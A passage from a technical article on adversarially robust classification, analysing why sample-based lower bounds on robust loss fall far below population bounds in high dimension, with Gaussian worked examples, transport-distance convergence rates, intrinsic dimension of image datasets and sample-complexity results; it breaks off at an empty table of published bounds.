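McDiarmid's inequality also limits how far a sample bound falls below its own average. Large samples therefore give similar values, but these values cluster around E[L_n(ε)], which may be far from L*(ε). In the example with 1,000 cells and n = 100, the sample bound has an average of 0.045 and a standard deviation of about 0.014, so its average is more than 30 standard deviations below L*(ε). Repeated samples of this size would give consistent results, all of them far too low.

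Averaging the bound over more samples of the same size makes the estimate of E[L_n(ε)] more precise but does not reduce the bias. Splitting a dataset into batches increases the bias, because each batch is smaller than the full dataset. In the same example, the bound averages 0.045 for ten batches of 100 points per class, while the average for a single sample of 1,000 per class is 0.238.

Kim and Kwon's central limit theorem, mentioned earlier, also describes how the sample value fluctuates around its own average. They prove a second theorem for fluctuations around the population value, using a smoothed version of the risk.

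Resampling from a single dataset doesn't help either. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws new samples from the dataset with replacement, which treats the dataset as the population. By the inequality proved above, the average bound of these resamples is at most L_n(ε), so it tends to be even further below the population bound. If the original sample has no conflicts, neither do the resamples, so their bounds are all exactly zero and show no spread, whatever the population bound is.

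### Positive bounds and zeros

If the sample bound exceeds the correction, the population bound is positive with the stated confidence, and the true value may be much higher. A sample bound of zero guarantees only that L*(ε) is at least some negative number, which is true of any loss.

A sample bound of zero doesn't show that the population bound is small, either. Suppose there are 2.5 billion cells and 5,000 points per class. The expected number of conflicts is n²/K = 0.01, so at least 99% of samples have a bound of zero, although L*(ε) is 1/2. If instead each cell contains only one class, L*(ε) is 0 and every sample bound is zero. The conflict graph is almost always empty in both cases, so it cannot show whether a perfect classifier exists or no classifier can beat guessing.

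Pydi and Jog found that the sample bound for several real datasets stayed at zero even at high budgets, because most of the sampled points were far apart. To learn more from an empty conflict graph, researchers need a larger sample or an assumption about how the data are distributed between the sampled points.

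## Why does the gap grow with the dimension of the data?

The population bound depends on how far apart the two classes lie in the directions that distinguish them, whereas the sample bound depends on the distances between individual points. Every coordinate in which the data vary adds to those distances, even if it does not help distinguish the classes. Extra coordinates can therefore remove every edge from the conflict graph while the population bound stays the same.

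Two classes with normal (Gaussian) distributions make a convenient example, because exact formulas exist for both the population bound and the collision probability.

### The exact bound for two Gaussian classes

Suppose classes A and B are equally frequent and normally distributed, with means μ and −μ. They share a covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair.

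In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues worked out the attacker's best strategy. The attacker moves every A point by −z and every B point by +z, with the same vector z for all points. The means are then μ − z and −μ + z, and the best z brings them as close together as the budget allows:

α = minimum of √((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)) over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε

L*(ε) = Q(α)

Here Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, so Q(0) = 1/2. The number α is the distance remaining between each mean and the midpoint, in units of the data's spread. Because of Σ⁻¹, a given distance counts for more in a direction where the data vary little.

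To see why no classifier can beat Q(α), note that the shifted classes are again two normal distributions, and Q(α) is their Bayes error. To see that some classifier reaches it, take a linear classifier that answers A whenever wᵀx is positive. A Euclidean attacker can lower wᵀx by at most ε‖w‖, so the robust loss is

Q((wᵀμ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw))

If α is positive and w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) for the best z, the fraction equals α, because the shift that brings the means closest together is also the shift that harms this classifier most.

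The formula is simplest when Σ is the identity matrix I, meaning that every coordinate has variance 1 and varies independently, and the attacker's budget is Euclidean. The best z then points along μ:

L*(ε) = Q(‖μ‖ − ε) for budgets up to ‖μ‖, and 1/2 for larger ones

For a fixed ‖μ‖, the lowest possible error rate does not depend on the dimension d. If ‖μ‖ = 2, it is 0.023 with no attacker, 0.159 at an attack budget of 1 and 0.5 at a budget of 2, whether the data have two coordinates or a hundred. This is because we can rotate the axes so that μ lies along the first coordinate. The other d − 1 coordinates then have the same distribution in both classes, so the best classifier ignores them.

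When the attacker's norm does not match the shape of the data, the best z no longer points along μ. For an ℓ∞ attacker and Σ = I, Bhagoji and colleagues show that the attacker shrinks each coordinate of the mean by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than ε. Suppose one coordinate of μ is 1 and 300 others are 0.1, which again gives ‖μ‖ = 2. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 erases all 300 weak coordinates and leaves α = 0.9, so the lowest possible error rate rises from 0.023 to 0.184. Doubling the budget to 0.2 raises it only to 0.212. The best classifier also changes with the budget, because weak coordinates stop being useful once the attacker can erase them.

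The same number α determines the lowest robust cross-entropy. After the shift, the best classifier outputs the correct probability of each class given x′. Let T be the logarithm of the odds that this classifier gives to the true class. For equally frequent classes, T is normally distributed with mean 2α² and variance 4α², and the loss on an input is ln(1 + e^(−T)). The population bound is therefore

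E[ln(1 + e^(−T))], where T has mean 2α² and variance 4α²

This equals ln 2 when α = 0 and about 0.356 when α = 1. If the classes are not equally frequent, the classifier adds the logarithm of their frequency ratio to the odds. This version follows the appendix of the 2021 paper by Bhagoji and colleagues. The theorem in the main text has sign errors.

### The experiment with 2 and 100 dimensions

Bhagoji and colleagues used this formula in 2021 to compare the two bounds on synthetic data. They gave each coordinate i its own variance Σ_ii, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and set its mean to

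μ_i = C·Σ_ii / √d

where C is a constant that controls the distance between the classes. The coordinates varied independently.

Dividing by √d keeps the distance between the classes from growing as coordinates are added. On average, ‖μ‖² is C²/3 in every dimension, and α² with no attacker is C²/2. The problem is therefore about equally hard in 2 and in 100 dimensions, at least for someone who knows the distribution. However, the average total variance is d/2, so it grows from 1 at d = 2 to 50 at d = 100.

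Bhagoji and colleagues plotted the population bound on cross-entropy against the sample bounds for 1,000 and 5,000 samples, at Euclidean budgets from 0 to 4.5. For d = 100, there was a clear gap between the population and sample bounds. At lower budgets the conflict graphs had no edges, so the sample bounds were zero even though the two distributions overlapped. For d = 2, with all other settings the same, the gap was small.

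Their explanation is that in high dimension, sampled points need a larger perturbation before their neighbourhoods meet, even if the underlying distributions overlap. The experiment's settings are consistent with this. For d = 100, the average squared distance between an A point and a B point is 100 plus a term for the class means, so half the typical distance is at least 5, which is larger than any budget in the plot.

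The paper and its appendix present results only for dimensions 2 and 100. The gap is larger at 100, but the results don't show how quickly it grows in between, or whether it would grow with different means and variances. A short calculation answers both questions.

### A ceiling on the sample bound

A matching cannot contain more edges than the conflict graph has. There are n² pairs of one A point and one B point, and each is in conflict with probability p(ε), so the expected number of edges is n²·p(ε). Dividing by 2n gives a ceiling on the average sample bound:

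E[L_n(ε)] ≤ n·p(ε) / 2

In the earlier example with K cells, p was 1/K and the average bound for small samples was close to this ceiling. When conflicts are common, the ceiling can exceed 1/2, and then it is useless.

The cross-entropy bound has a similar ceiling. A classifier can give the true class probability 1/2 at every point that has a conflict and probability 1 at every other point. Each edge involves two points, so on average at most a fraction n·p(ε) of the points have a conflict, and the average cross-entropy bound is at most n·p(ε)·ln 2.

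To find p(ε) for the Gaussian example with Σ = I and ‖μ‖ = 2, consider the difference between a random A point and a random B point. It is normally distributed with mean 2μ and a variance of 2 in every coordinate. The average squared distance between the points is therefore

4‖μ‖² + 2d = 16 + 2d

At a budget of 1, two points conflict only if their squared distance is at most 4. For d = 100, the average squared distance is 216, of which 16 comes from the distance between the class means and 200 from noise.

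Half the squared distance has a noncentral chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom and noncentrality 8, and p(1) is the probability that it is at most 2. The population bound is 0.159 in every row of the table.

| d | Half the typical A–B distance | p(1) | Ceiling on the average sample bound for n = 5,000 | n at which the ceiling reaches 0.159 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.047 | none (above 1/2) | 7 |
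| 10 | 3.0 | 1.25 × 10^−4 | 0.31 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 2.9 × 10^−9 | 7.3 × 10^−6 | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 2.4 × 10^−67 | 6 × 10^−64 | 1.3 × 10^66 |

With 5,000 points per class, the ceiling does not rule out a small gap at d = 10. At d = 20, the sample bound is practically zero because the expected number of conflicts is about 0.07, so roughly 93% or more of samples have none. At d = 100, no dataset could be large enough, since it would need more points than there are atoms in the Earth (about 10^50).

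The last column understates the number of points needed because it assumes that no two conflicts share a point. It gives the number at which the average sample bound could first equal the population bound under that assumption. In two dimensions, for example, seven points per class would have about 2.3 conflicts on average, and some of these would share a point.

The results for cross-entropy are similar. Its population bound in this example is 0.356, and its ceiling reaches that value at about 4,100 points per class for d = 10 and about 2 × 10^66 for d = 100.

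### Why conflicts disappear so quickly

Each additional coordinate adds an independent, non-negative amount to the squared distance between two points. The average squared distance grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d. The distance therefore grows like √(2d), with a standard deviation that stays close to 1. Mathematicians call this the concentration of distances. At d = 100, nearly all A–B pairs are between 12 and 18 apart, but two points conflict at budget 1 only if they are at most 2 apart.

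The volume of a ball gives an explicit limit on p(ε). Two points conflict if the difference between them falls in a ball of radius 2ε around zero. When Σ = I, the density of that difference is never higher than (4π)^(−d/2), and for even d the ball has volume π^(d/2)·(2ε)^d / (d/2)!. Multiplying the two gives

p(ε) ≤ ε^d / (d/2)!

For any fixed budget, the factorial eventually outgrows the power, so p(ε) falls faster than exponentially with d. If n is also fixed, the average sample bound tends to zero. To prevent this, the budget must grow to at least about 0.43·√d, by Stirling's approximation, which is 4.3 for d = 100. In the population problem, the attacker needs a budget of only 2 to reduce every classifier to guessing, in any dimension.

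The two attackers differ in which class B points they can pair with a class A point. In the population, the best attack pairs a class A point at x with class B mass at exactly x − 2z and moves both to x − z. A continuous distribution with positive density everywhere has some mass at every such location. A sample has only n class B points, so the attacker must use whichever is nearest.

For d = 2 and n = 5,000, the nearest sampled B point is typically about 0.1 from the ideal location, so the attacker loses little. For d = 100, the nearest sampled B point is typically about 11 away, even though x itself is only 2 from the ideal location. Most of the distance of 11 lies in directions unrelated to the class. The attacker still has to cover that distance, because a classifier that sees all 100 coordinates can use them to recognize individual sampled points.

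General guarantees for learning also weaken as the dimension d grows. For d ≥ 3, Kim and Kwon prove an upper bound of order n^(−1/d) on the average excess loss of a classifier fitted to n data points, though only for smoothed attack costs.

A good classifier can be easy to learn even when the gap is large. In the Gaussian example, a simple method sets w to the difference between the two sample means. With 5,000 points per class and d = 100, this direction is off by about 3 degrees, and the classifier's robust loss on new data at budget 1 is about 0.159, almost exactly the optimum. The bound computed from the same sample is zero. The method succeeds because it is restricted to linear classifiers, while the sample bound applies to all classifiers, including those that memorize the sample.

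The number of samples needed for learning also grows much more slowly with dimension than the number needed to lift the ceiling to the population bound, which grows roughly like (d/2)! in the worked example. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues described an earlier result by Schmidt and colleagues for Gaussian data with low noise and an ℓ∞ attacker, where the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier is at most proportional to d at a fixed budget.

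### How the gap changes with the budget

With no attacker, the gap in the Gaussian example equals the Bayes error, 0.023, in every dimension. Dimension begins to affect the gap as the attacker's budget rises. For d = 100 and n = 5,000, the gap is 0.159 at a budget of 1 and 0.5 at a budget of 2. A gap of 0.5 is the largest possible for two equally frequent classes, except in negligibly rare samples.

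The gap persists over a wide range of budgets. The expected number of conflicts among the 25 million A–B pairs reaches one only at a budget of about 4.7. At a budget of 5, there are about 21 conflicts on average, and the average sample bound is still at most about 0.002.

Collecting more data moves the start of the curve only slightly. With 1,000 points per class, the first conflict is expected at a budget of about 5.0, and increasing to 5,000 points per class lowers this threshold by 0.3.

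The gap closes at still larger budgets. At a budget of 7.3, about half of all A–B pairs are in conflict, because 7.3 is half the typical distance. Each point then has around 2,500 possible partners, and nearly all points can be matched. Once the budget reaches half the largest distance between an A point and a B point, the sample bound is exactly 1/2, the same as the population bound.

This sequence can be misleading in practice. The sample curve starts at zero, rises steeply and levels off at 1/2, much as one would expect of a population curve, so one cannot tell from its shape that it is shifted to the right, in this case by several units.

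### Changing what stays fixed

The attacker in the example arguably gets weaker as the dimension grows, because its budget stays at 1 while the typical length of an input increases like √d. Does the gap still grow if the total noise stays the same?

To test this, keep ‖μ‖ = 2 but set Σ = I/d, so that the variances of all coordinates add up to 1. The population bound becomes

L*(ε) = Q(√d·(‖μ‖ − ε)) for budgets up to ‖μ‖, and 1/2 for larger ones

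Now the dimension does matter. As d grows, the curve turns into a step: the lowest possible loss is nearly zero for budgets clearly below ‖μ‖ and 1/2 from ‖μ‖ upwards. The average squared distance between an A point and a B point is 4‖μ‖² + 2, so half the typical distance is

√(‖μ‖² + 1/2)

With ‖μ‖ = 2, this budget is 2.12. For a fixed sample size and very large d, almost all pairs come into conflict close to this budget, so the gap is nearly 1/2 for budgets between 2 and 2.12 and close to zero elsewhere.

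The next table compares the two cases for n = 5,000. The "first conflict" is the budget at which the expected number of conflicts reaches one. The population bound reaches 1/2 at a budget of 2 in every row.

| d | First conflict, Σ = I | Half the typical distance, Σ = I | First conflict, Σ = I/d | Half the typical distance, Σ = I/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
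| 10,000 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 2.08 | 2.12 |

With Σ = I/d and d = 100, conflicts begin while the population bound is below 0.01, so the gap can grow much less. At d = 10,000, the gap is 1/2 over a range of budgets only about 0.08 wide. With Σ = I, the corresponding range runs from 2 to 68.

The gap therefore does not grow with dimension at every budget and under every scaling. For both choices of Σ, it is large between ‖μ‖, where the population bound reaches 1/2, and roughly half the typical distance between points, which in general is

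√(‖μ‖² + (total variance)/2)

If the distance between the class means is fixed, this range widens with d when the total variance grows, as in the experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues, but not when the total variance is constant. Changing Σ from I to I/d keeps the total variance constant and is equivalent to keeping Σ = I and multiplying both ‖μ‖ and the budget by √d. In those units, the distance between the class means grows at the same rate as the typical distance between points in the same class.

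The gap also depends on how the total variance is spread across directions. Suppose d = 100 and the variance is 1 along μ, 99 in one other direction and zero in the remaining 98. The total variance is 100 and the average squared distance is 216, both the same as with Σ = I. The population bound at budget 1 is still 0.159. But the collision probability rises from 2.4 × 10^−67 to about 0.0056, and the ceiling reaches the population bound at 56 points per class.

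The average distance is the same in both cases, but with a single noisy direction, many pairs happen to be close. With 99 noisy directions, a pair has to be close in all of them at once, which is much rarer. A large gap therefore requires both variation in many directions and a typical distance that is large compared with the budget.

The gap also grows with dimension under the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose again that Σ = I, and that all coordinates of μ are equal with ‖μ‖ = 2. For d = 100, each coordinate of μ is 0.2, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 erases the difference between the classes and the population bound is 1/2. Two sampled points from opposite classes conflict only if they differ by at most 0.4 in every coordinate. This holds for each coordinate with probability 0.214, and for all 100 with probability about 10^−67. In two dimensions, the budget that erases the difference is 1.41, and two such points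 conflict at that budget with probability 0.25.

The effect does not require normally distributed data. Suppose each pixel of a 28 × 28 picture is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and coin flips assign the labels A and B. No classifier can beat guessing, even without an attacker, so the population bound is 1/2. The squared difference between two pictures averages 1/6 per pixel, or about 131 in total, but two pictures conflict at a Euclidean budget of 3 only if their squared difference is at most 36. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded independent variables strays from its average, shows that the probability of a conflict between a given pair is at most about 1.2 × 10^−10. With 5,000 pictures per class, at least 99.7% of samples have no conflicts and therefore have a sample bound of zero.

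In real photographs, however, neighbouring pixels tend to change together. A coordinate that is constant across the data adds nothing to any distance between data points, and one that copies another adds no new direction of variation. The number of pixels can therefore greatly exceed the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary at a given scale.

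## How many samples would close the gap?

The gap closes when the sampled points lie close together relative to the attacker's budget. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data. At a few special budgets, no number of samples is enough.

### The attacker as a mover of distributions

An attacker with budget ε turns the distribution of class A into a new distribution A′ by moving every input at most ε. In terms of the W∞ distance, the attacker can create any distribution within distance ε of the original. If the attacker's choice is fixed, the classifier faces an ordinary problem without an attacker, and its lowest possible error rate is the Bayes error. Pydi and Jog prove that the population bound is the worst such Bayes error:

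L*(ε) = largest Bayes error over all pairs A′, B′ with W∞(A, A′) ≤ ε and W∞(B, B′) ≤ ε

In this formula, the attacker commits to A′ and B′ before the classifier is chosen, while in the original definition the attacker reacts to the classifier. The theorem shows that the order doesn't matter. In the earlier example of two overlapping intervals, the worst pair is the same two intervals, each shifted by ε towards the other.

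The theorem applies to any two distributions, including the finite distributions that put equal weight on each sampled point, so it also describes L_n(ε).

### Trapping the sample bound between two population bounds

Suppose that each class's sample lies within W∞ distance r of its population. Anything the attacker can create from the sample with budget ε, the attacker can also create from the population with budget ε + r, by first moving the population onto the sample. The same argument works in the other direction with budget ε − r. Therefore

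L*(ε − r) ≤ L_n(ε) ≤ L*(ε + r)

The sample curve is thus the population curve with a horizontal error of at most r. The left inequality limits the gap to L*(ε) − L*(ε − r). If r is larger than ε, the left side has a negative budget and the inequality gives no information. With no attacker, ε is 0, so this happens for every r above zero, and the sample bound can stay at zero however many points one collects.

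The argument requires each class to make up the same share of the sample as of the population. If the shares differ by some amount, every classifier's robust loss changes by at most that amount, so one can widen the two limits accordingly.

A second condition rules out extreme outliers. A normal distribution has some mass arbitrarily far from any finite set of points, so its W∞ distance from every sample is infinite. Separate clusters cause a similar problem. Suppose half of all handwritten sevens have a crossbar, half do not, and nothing lies in between. In a sample of 5,000 sevens, the share with a crossbar is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, and this surplus must be moved the whole distance between the clusters.

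Both problems disappear if one ignores a small share δ of the mass in each class. If the remaining mass moves at most r, the inequalities hold with an extra error of δ:

L*(ε − r) − δ ≤ L_n(ε) ≤ L*(ε + r) + δ

As n grows, r and δ can both shrink to zero, and the gap then closes at every positive budget where the population curve has no jump. At a jump, the gap can stay open however large n gets. Suppose class A is uniform on a horizontal square and class B is uniform on an identical square 2ε directly above it. The attacker can move both classes to the square halfway between them, so L*(ε) = 1/2. Two sampled points conflict only if one is exactly above the other, which has probability zero, so L_n(ε) = 0 for every n. With a budget 10% larger, points conflict if their horizontal distance is at most about 0.92ε, and the gap closes once the sample is dense enough.

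### How quickly a sample fills its population

How large is r for a sample of n points? García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, prove an upper limit. Except with a probability that shrinks faster than 1/n,

r ≤ C·(ln n / n)^(1/d) for d ≥ 3

The constant C depends on the density and on the region the data occupy, including its dimension. The region must be bounded and connected with a reasonably regular boundary, and the density must stay between two positive constants. For a uniform distribution on a cube, Shor and Yukich had already proved a lower bound of the same order, so the rate cannot be improved in general.

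The rate comes from regions with no sampled points, because the population mass in a large empty region has to travel at least to its edge. If a unit cube is divided into about n / ln n small cubes, each contains ln n sampled points on average and is empty with probability about 1/n. Much smaller cubes would often be empty, so the critical side length is (ln n / n)^(1/d).

For a ten-dimensional unit cube, setting this length to 0.1 gives n / ln n = 10^10, so the required sample is on the order of 10^10 points per class, up to the constant and the logarithm. A volume calculation confirms this scale without any unknown constant. Each sampled point can represent only the population mass within 0.1 of it, and a ten-dimensional ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of about 2.6 × 10^−10, so covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion such balls. Halving the radius to 0.05 would multiply the required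 number of points by about 2^10, or 1,024.

Suppose class A is uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube and class B is uniform on the same cube shifted by 0.5 along the first axis. The other nine coordinates carry no information about the class, so L*(ε) = 0.25 + ε for Euclidean budgets up to 0.25, as in the interval example. At a budget of 0.1, the population bound is 0.35. A sample with r = 0.1 guarantees only that the sample bound is at least L*(0) = 0.25, so the gap could still be 0.1 even with billions of points per class.

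The guarantee is pessimistic because the sample bound can be accurate even when r is large, but the number of samples actually needed is still high. In this example, two random points from different classes conflict with probability at most 1.3 × 10^−7, so by the ceiling n·p(ε)/2, reducing the average gap to 0.1 requires at least about 3.8 million points per class.

### Covering numbers replace the number of coordinates

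Real data rarely fill a cube, so the number of coordinates matters less than the number of small regions the data occupy. The covering number N(r) of a set is the smallest number of balls of diameter r needed to cover it. As r shrinks, N(r) grows like (1/r)^d for a d-dimensional cube but only like 1/r for a smooth curve, even one in a thousand-dimensional space.

A short argument turns covering numbers into an upper limit on the gap. Divide the space that a class occupies into N(r) pieces of diameter at most r, and compare the share of the population in each piece with the share of the sample. Mass that stays within its piece moves at most r. The remaining mass is the surplus of some pieces over others, and its average share is at most ½·√(N(r)/n). If N(r) pieces suffice for either class, it follows from the previous inequalities that

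E[L_n(ε)] ≥ L*(ε − r) − ½·√(N(r)/n) for every r up to ε

This inequality doesn't require a connected region or a minimum density. In the earlier example with K cells, each class occupies K single spots, so r can be zero and N(0) = K. With 1,000 cells and 100,000 points per class, the inequality gives an average gap of at most 0.05, and the actual average is 0.028.

In high dimension, the inequality guarantees a small gap only for very large samples. For the two shifted cubes, it needs about 6 × 10^18 points per class to guarantee an average gap of at most 0.1, far more than the 3.8 million known to be necessary.

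If N(r) grows like (1/r)^s and the population curve has a limited slope, the best choice of r gives an upper bound of order n^(−1/(s+2)) on the average gap. The gap is much smaller for some distributions. In the example with K cells, it is about 0.28·√(K/n) once n is well above K, so it falls like n^(−1/2). The gap is zero for every n if the classes are more than 2ε apart, and it never shrinks for the two parallel squares. A rate for the gap therefore exists only for a specified kind of distribution, and the general upper and lower bounds derived here do not match.

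The lower limit also grows exponentially with s. If data of intrinsic dimension s are spread fairly evenly, the probability that two random points lie within 2ε of each other is of order ε^s for small ε, so the sample bound stays close to zero until n is of order ε^(−s), whatever the population bound is.

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, use the same comparison of pieces to study W_p distances, which average the distances that mass travels instead of taking the largest. For data on a smooth surface of dimension s, they show that the distance between sample and population falls roughly like n^(−1/s) when s is large enough compared with p. The dimension of the surrounding space does not affect this rate. Their lower bound holds for any n points, however well chosen, and it also applies to W∞ because W∞ is never smaller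 than W_p. Their upper bound does not carry over directly, because a small share of the mass may travel much farther than average.

### What is the intrinsic dimension of images?

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In s dimensions, the number of points within a small radius grows like the radius to the power s, so when s is large, the tenth-nearest neighbour is only slightly farther away than the first. They used this relationship to infer s from the distances, assuming that the density is about constant around each image.

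The table gives the range of their estimates for 3 to 20 neighbours. The last column shows how much larger a sample has to be to halve r, ignoring logarithms.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Increase in n to halve r |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 130 to 8,200 times |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 | 8,200 to 67 million times |
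| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 | 67 million to 8.8 trillion times |

These dimensions are far smaller than the number of pixels, but the increases in the last column are still too large to achieve for the photographs. Doubling a dataset of intrinsic dimension 26 reduces r by less than 3%.

The estimates are also uncertain. They rise with the number of neighbours used, by a factor of about two for CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues tested the method on dog images from a generator with only ten free inputs, so the dimension could not exceed ten. The estimates settled near ten, which supports the method for generated images, but real photographs may violate its assumptions.

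Even a correct estimate of the dimension describes the data only at the scale of the distances between neighbouring images. Conflicts at budget ε depend on the data at a scale of 2ε, which may be smaller, and the dimension can differ at that scale.

### Small-scale noise can restore the high dimension

Suppose the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, with a little independent noise in every coordinate. They look low-dimensional at scales larger than the noise but fill the whole space at smaller scales. Weed and Bach show that the convergence rate changes accordingly. If all the data lie within distance η of a set of dimension s, and the whole dataset has diameter 1, the fast rate n^(−1/s) holds until n reaches about (3η)^(−s), which is about 37,000 points for s = 3 and η = 0.01. If the noise fills 100 dimensions, the rate eventually slows to n^(−1/100), and halving the distance between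 the sample and the population then takes about 10^30 times as many points.

Whether noise affects adversarial loss depends on its size relative to the budget. For 28 × 28 pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel raises the average squared distance between two pictures by 2 × 784 × 0.05², or about 3.9. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, two pictures conflict only if their squared distance is at most 1, so the noise removes practically every conflict. At a budget of 3, the limit is 36, and the noise adds only about a ninth of that.

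The same noise cannot lower the population bound. For any attack that moves a clean picture x to x′, the attacker can move x plus its noise to x′ plus the same noise. The two attacked classes are then at least as hard to tell apart as they were without noise. Noise therefore widens the gap wherever it removes conflicts from the sample.

Pope and colleagues raised the intrinsic dimension of real image datasets by adding noise. They drew the noise from a randomly oriented cube of chosen dimension in pixel space, so the noisy data had at least that dimension.

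### Learning a robust classifier is a different problem

Estimating the population bound L*(ε) is a different problem from learning a classifier whose robust loss on new data is close to L*(ε). Papers on the "sample complexity" of robustness usually study learning, so their results don't show how many samples would close the gap. In the earlier 100-dimensional Gaussian example, 5,000 points per class were enough to learn an almost optimal classifier, although the sample bound was still zero. In other problems, a sample can also be large enough to estimate the bound but too small to learn a near-optimal classifier.

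Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, where θ has length about √d and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with an error rate of at most 1% when there is no attacker. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, they prove limits in both directions:

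- With about ε²√d examples, for budgets up to 1/4, averaging the examples gives a linear classifier with a robust loss of at most 1%.
- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an average robust loss of almost 1/2.

The first bound is an upper bound on the number of examples needed, and the second is a lower bound. At a fixed perturbation budget, robustness therefore requires about √d times as many examples.

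A numerical case shows that the gap has little to do with how many samples are needed to learn a robust classifier. Let d = 10,000, with every coordinate of θ equal to 1 or −1 and noise of standard deviation 5. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the exact Gaussian formula gives a population bound below 10^−50. The average sample bound lies between zero and that value, so the gap is practically zero at any sample size. Yet a classifier learned from one example typically has a robust loss of about 1/2, even though its error rate without an attacker is below 0.001. With four examples, its robust loss also falls below 0.001.

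The number of examples needed for robust learning can also depend on the type of classifier. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is 1 or −1, and robust linear classifiers again need many more examples than ordinary ones. Rounding each coordinate of the attacked input back to 1 or −1 before applying a linear classifier removes the need for these extra examples. The gap between the bounds does not depend on the type of classifier, because both bounds already allow every classifier.

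### The exact cost of learning in a Gaussian model

Bhagoji and colleagues removed the logarithm that separates the two limits of Schmidt and colleagues. In their 2019 model, the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and the learner knows that the mean μ was itself drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/m in each coordinate. After k examples in total, the learner's best estimate of μ is the posterior mean, written μ̂ here. The best classifier treats μ̂ as the true mean and the noise as slightly larger. Against a Euclidean attacker, the lowest average robust loss of any learning rule is therefore

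E[ Q( max(‖μ̂‖ − ε, 0) / √(1 + 1/(m + k)) ) ]

where Q is again the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. The published formula leaves out the term 1/(m + k), which hardly matters when m + k is large.

With d = 100 and m = 25, the mean has a typical length of 2, as in the earlier example. At a budget of 1, the formula gives these values:

| Training examples in total | Lowest average robust loss |
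|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.168 |
| Mean known exactly | 0.162 |

A thousand examples bring the learner within 0.01 of the optimum.

This result also explains an apparent conflict between two published rates. Bhagoji and colleagues write that the number of examples needed in Schmidt and colleagues' model is proportional to d, because they measure the budget in units of the noise. When the budget is measured in the original units, the same number is proportional to √d.

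### Learning when a perfect classifier exists

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, consider data for which some linear classifier has a robust loss of zero. Both bounds are then zero for every sample, so there is no gap to close, but learning a robust classifier can still require many examples. For every algorithm and every number k of training examples, they construct a distribution of this kind on which the algorithm's average robust loss is at least of order d/k, where d is the dimension. On the same distributions, a standard method that maximizes the distance between the data and the decision boundary has an ordinary error rate at most of order 1/k.

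Learning is difficult here because the perfect classifier has no slack, so the learner must see enough examples near the boundary to place it precisely. If the classes are separated by a margin γ more than the budget requires, another algorithm has an average robust loss of at most order 1/(γ²k) for data of fixed diameter, a bound that does not depend on the dimension.

### Minimax rates for general distributions

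Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that the best classifier is linear. They ask for the minimax rate, which is the average excess loss of the best learning method on the worst distribution in a given family. Their family has two parameters. The smoothness β describes how gradually the probability of each class changes with the input. The margin exponent α describes how rarely this probability is close to 1/2, with larger values meaning fewer ambiguous inputs. (This α is unrelated to the one in the Gaussian formula.)

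They measure the excess over the Bayes error L*(0), not over L*(ε). If the smoothness is the same in every direction, the minimax rate for k training examples is

k^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + attack cost

Upper and lower bounds that agree up to constant factors establish both terms. The first term shrinks with more data, but slowly in high dimension. For β = 1, α = 1/2 and d = 10, it is k^(−1/8), so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many examples. For d = 100, the same reduction takes 10^68 times as many.

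The increase in loss caused by the attack, from L*(0) to L*(ε), does not depend on k. It is of order ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) when αβ is below 1, and proportional to ε when αβ is above 1. In the example with β = 1 and α = 1/2, it is of order ε^0.75. Even a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution cannot avoid this increase in the worst case.

For d = 10 in this example, the two terms are of equal order at a budget of about k^(−1/6), or 0.1 for a million examples, ignoring constants. More data would help most at smaller budgets and little at larger ones, where the attack term dominates. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, found the same structure when predicting a number instead of a class, including a critical budget above which the attack determines the rate.

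These rates describe the loss of a learned classifier, not the sample bound. With no attacker, the loss of the best learning method approaches the Bayes error as the number of examples grows, while the sample bound stays at zero.

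## What do the bounds computed on image datasets tell us?

For photographs, the published sample bounds are zero at the budgets researchers usually train against. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, these are commonly 0.5 in Euclidean distance and 8/255, or about 0.03, in ℓ∞ distance. The bounds become positive only at budgets several times as large. Some researchers take the zeros as evidence that training methods are far from optimal, and others as evidence that accurate and robust classifiers exist. Both conclusions depend on which data the bounds apply to.

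### The published values

Most of the experiments use two classes from a ten-class dataset. In CIFAR-10, classes 3, 5 and 7 are cats, dogs and horses. In Fashion-MNIST, classes 3 and 7 are dresses and sneakers. The values in the table are error rates unless labeled as cross-entropy.

| Source | Images | Number per class | Norm | Sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
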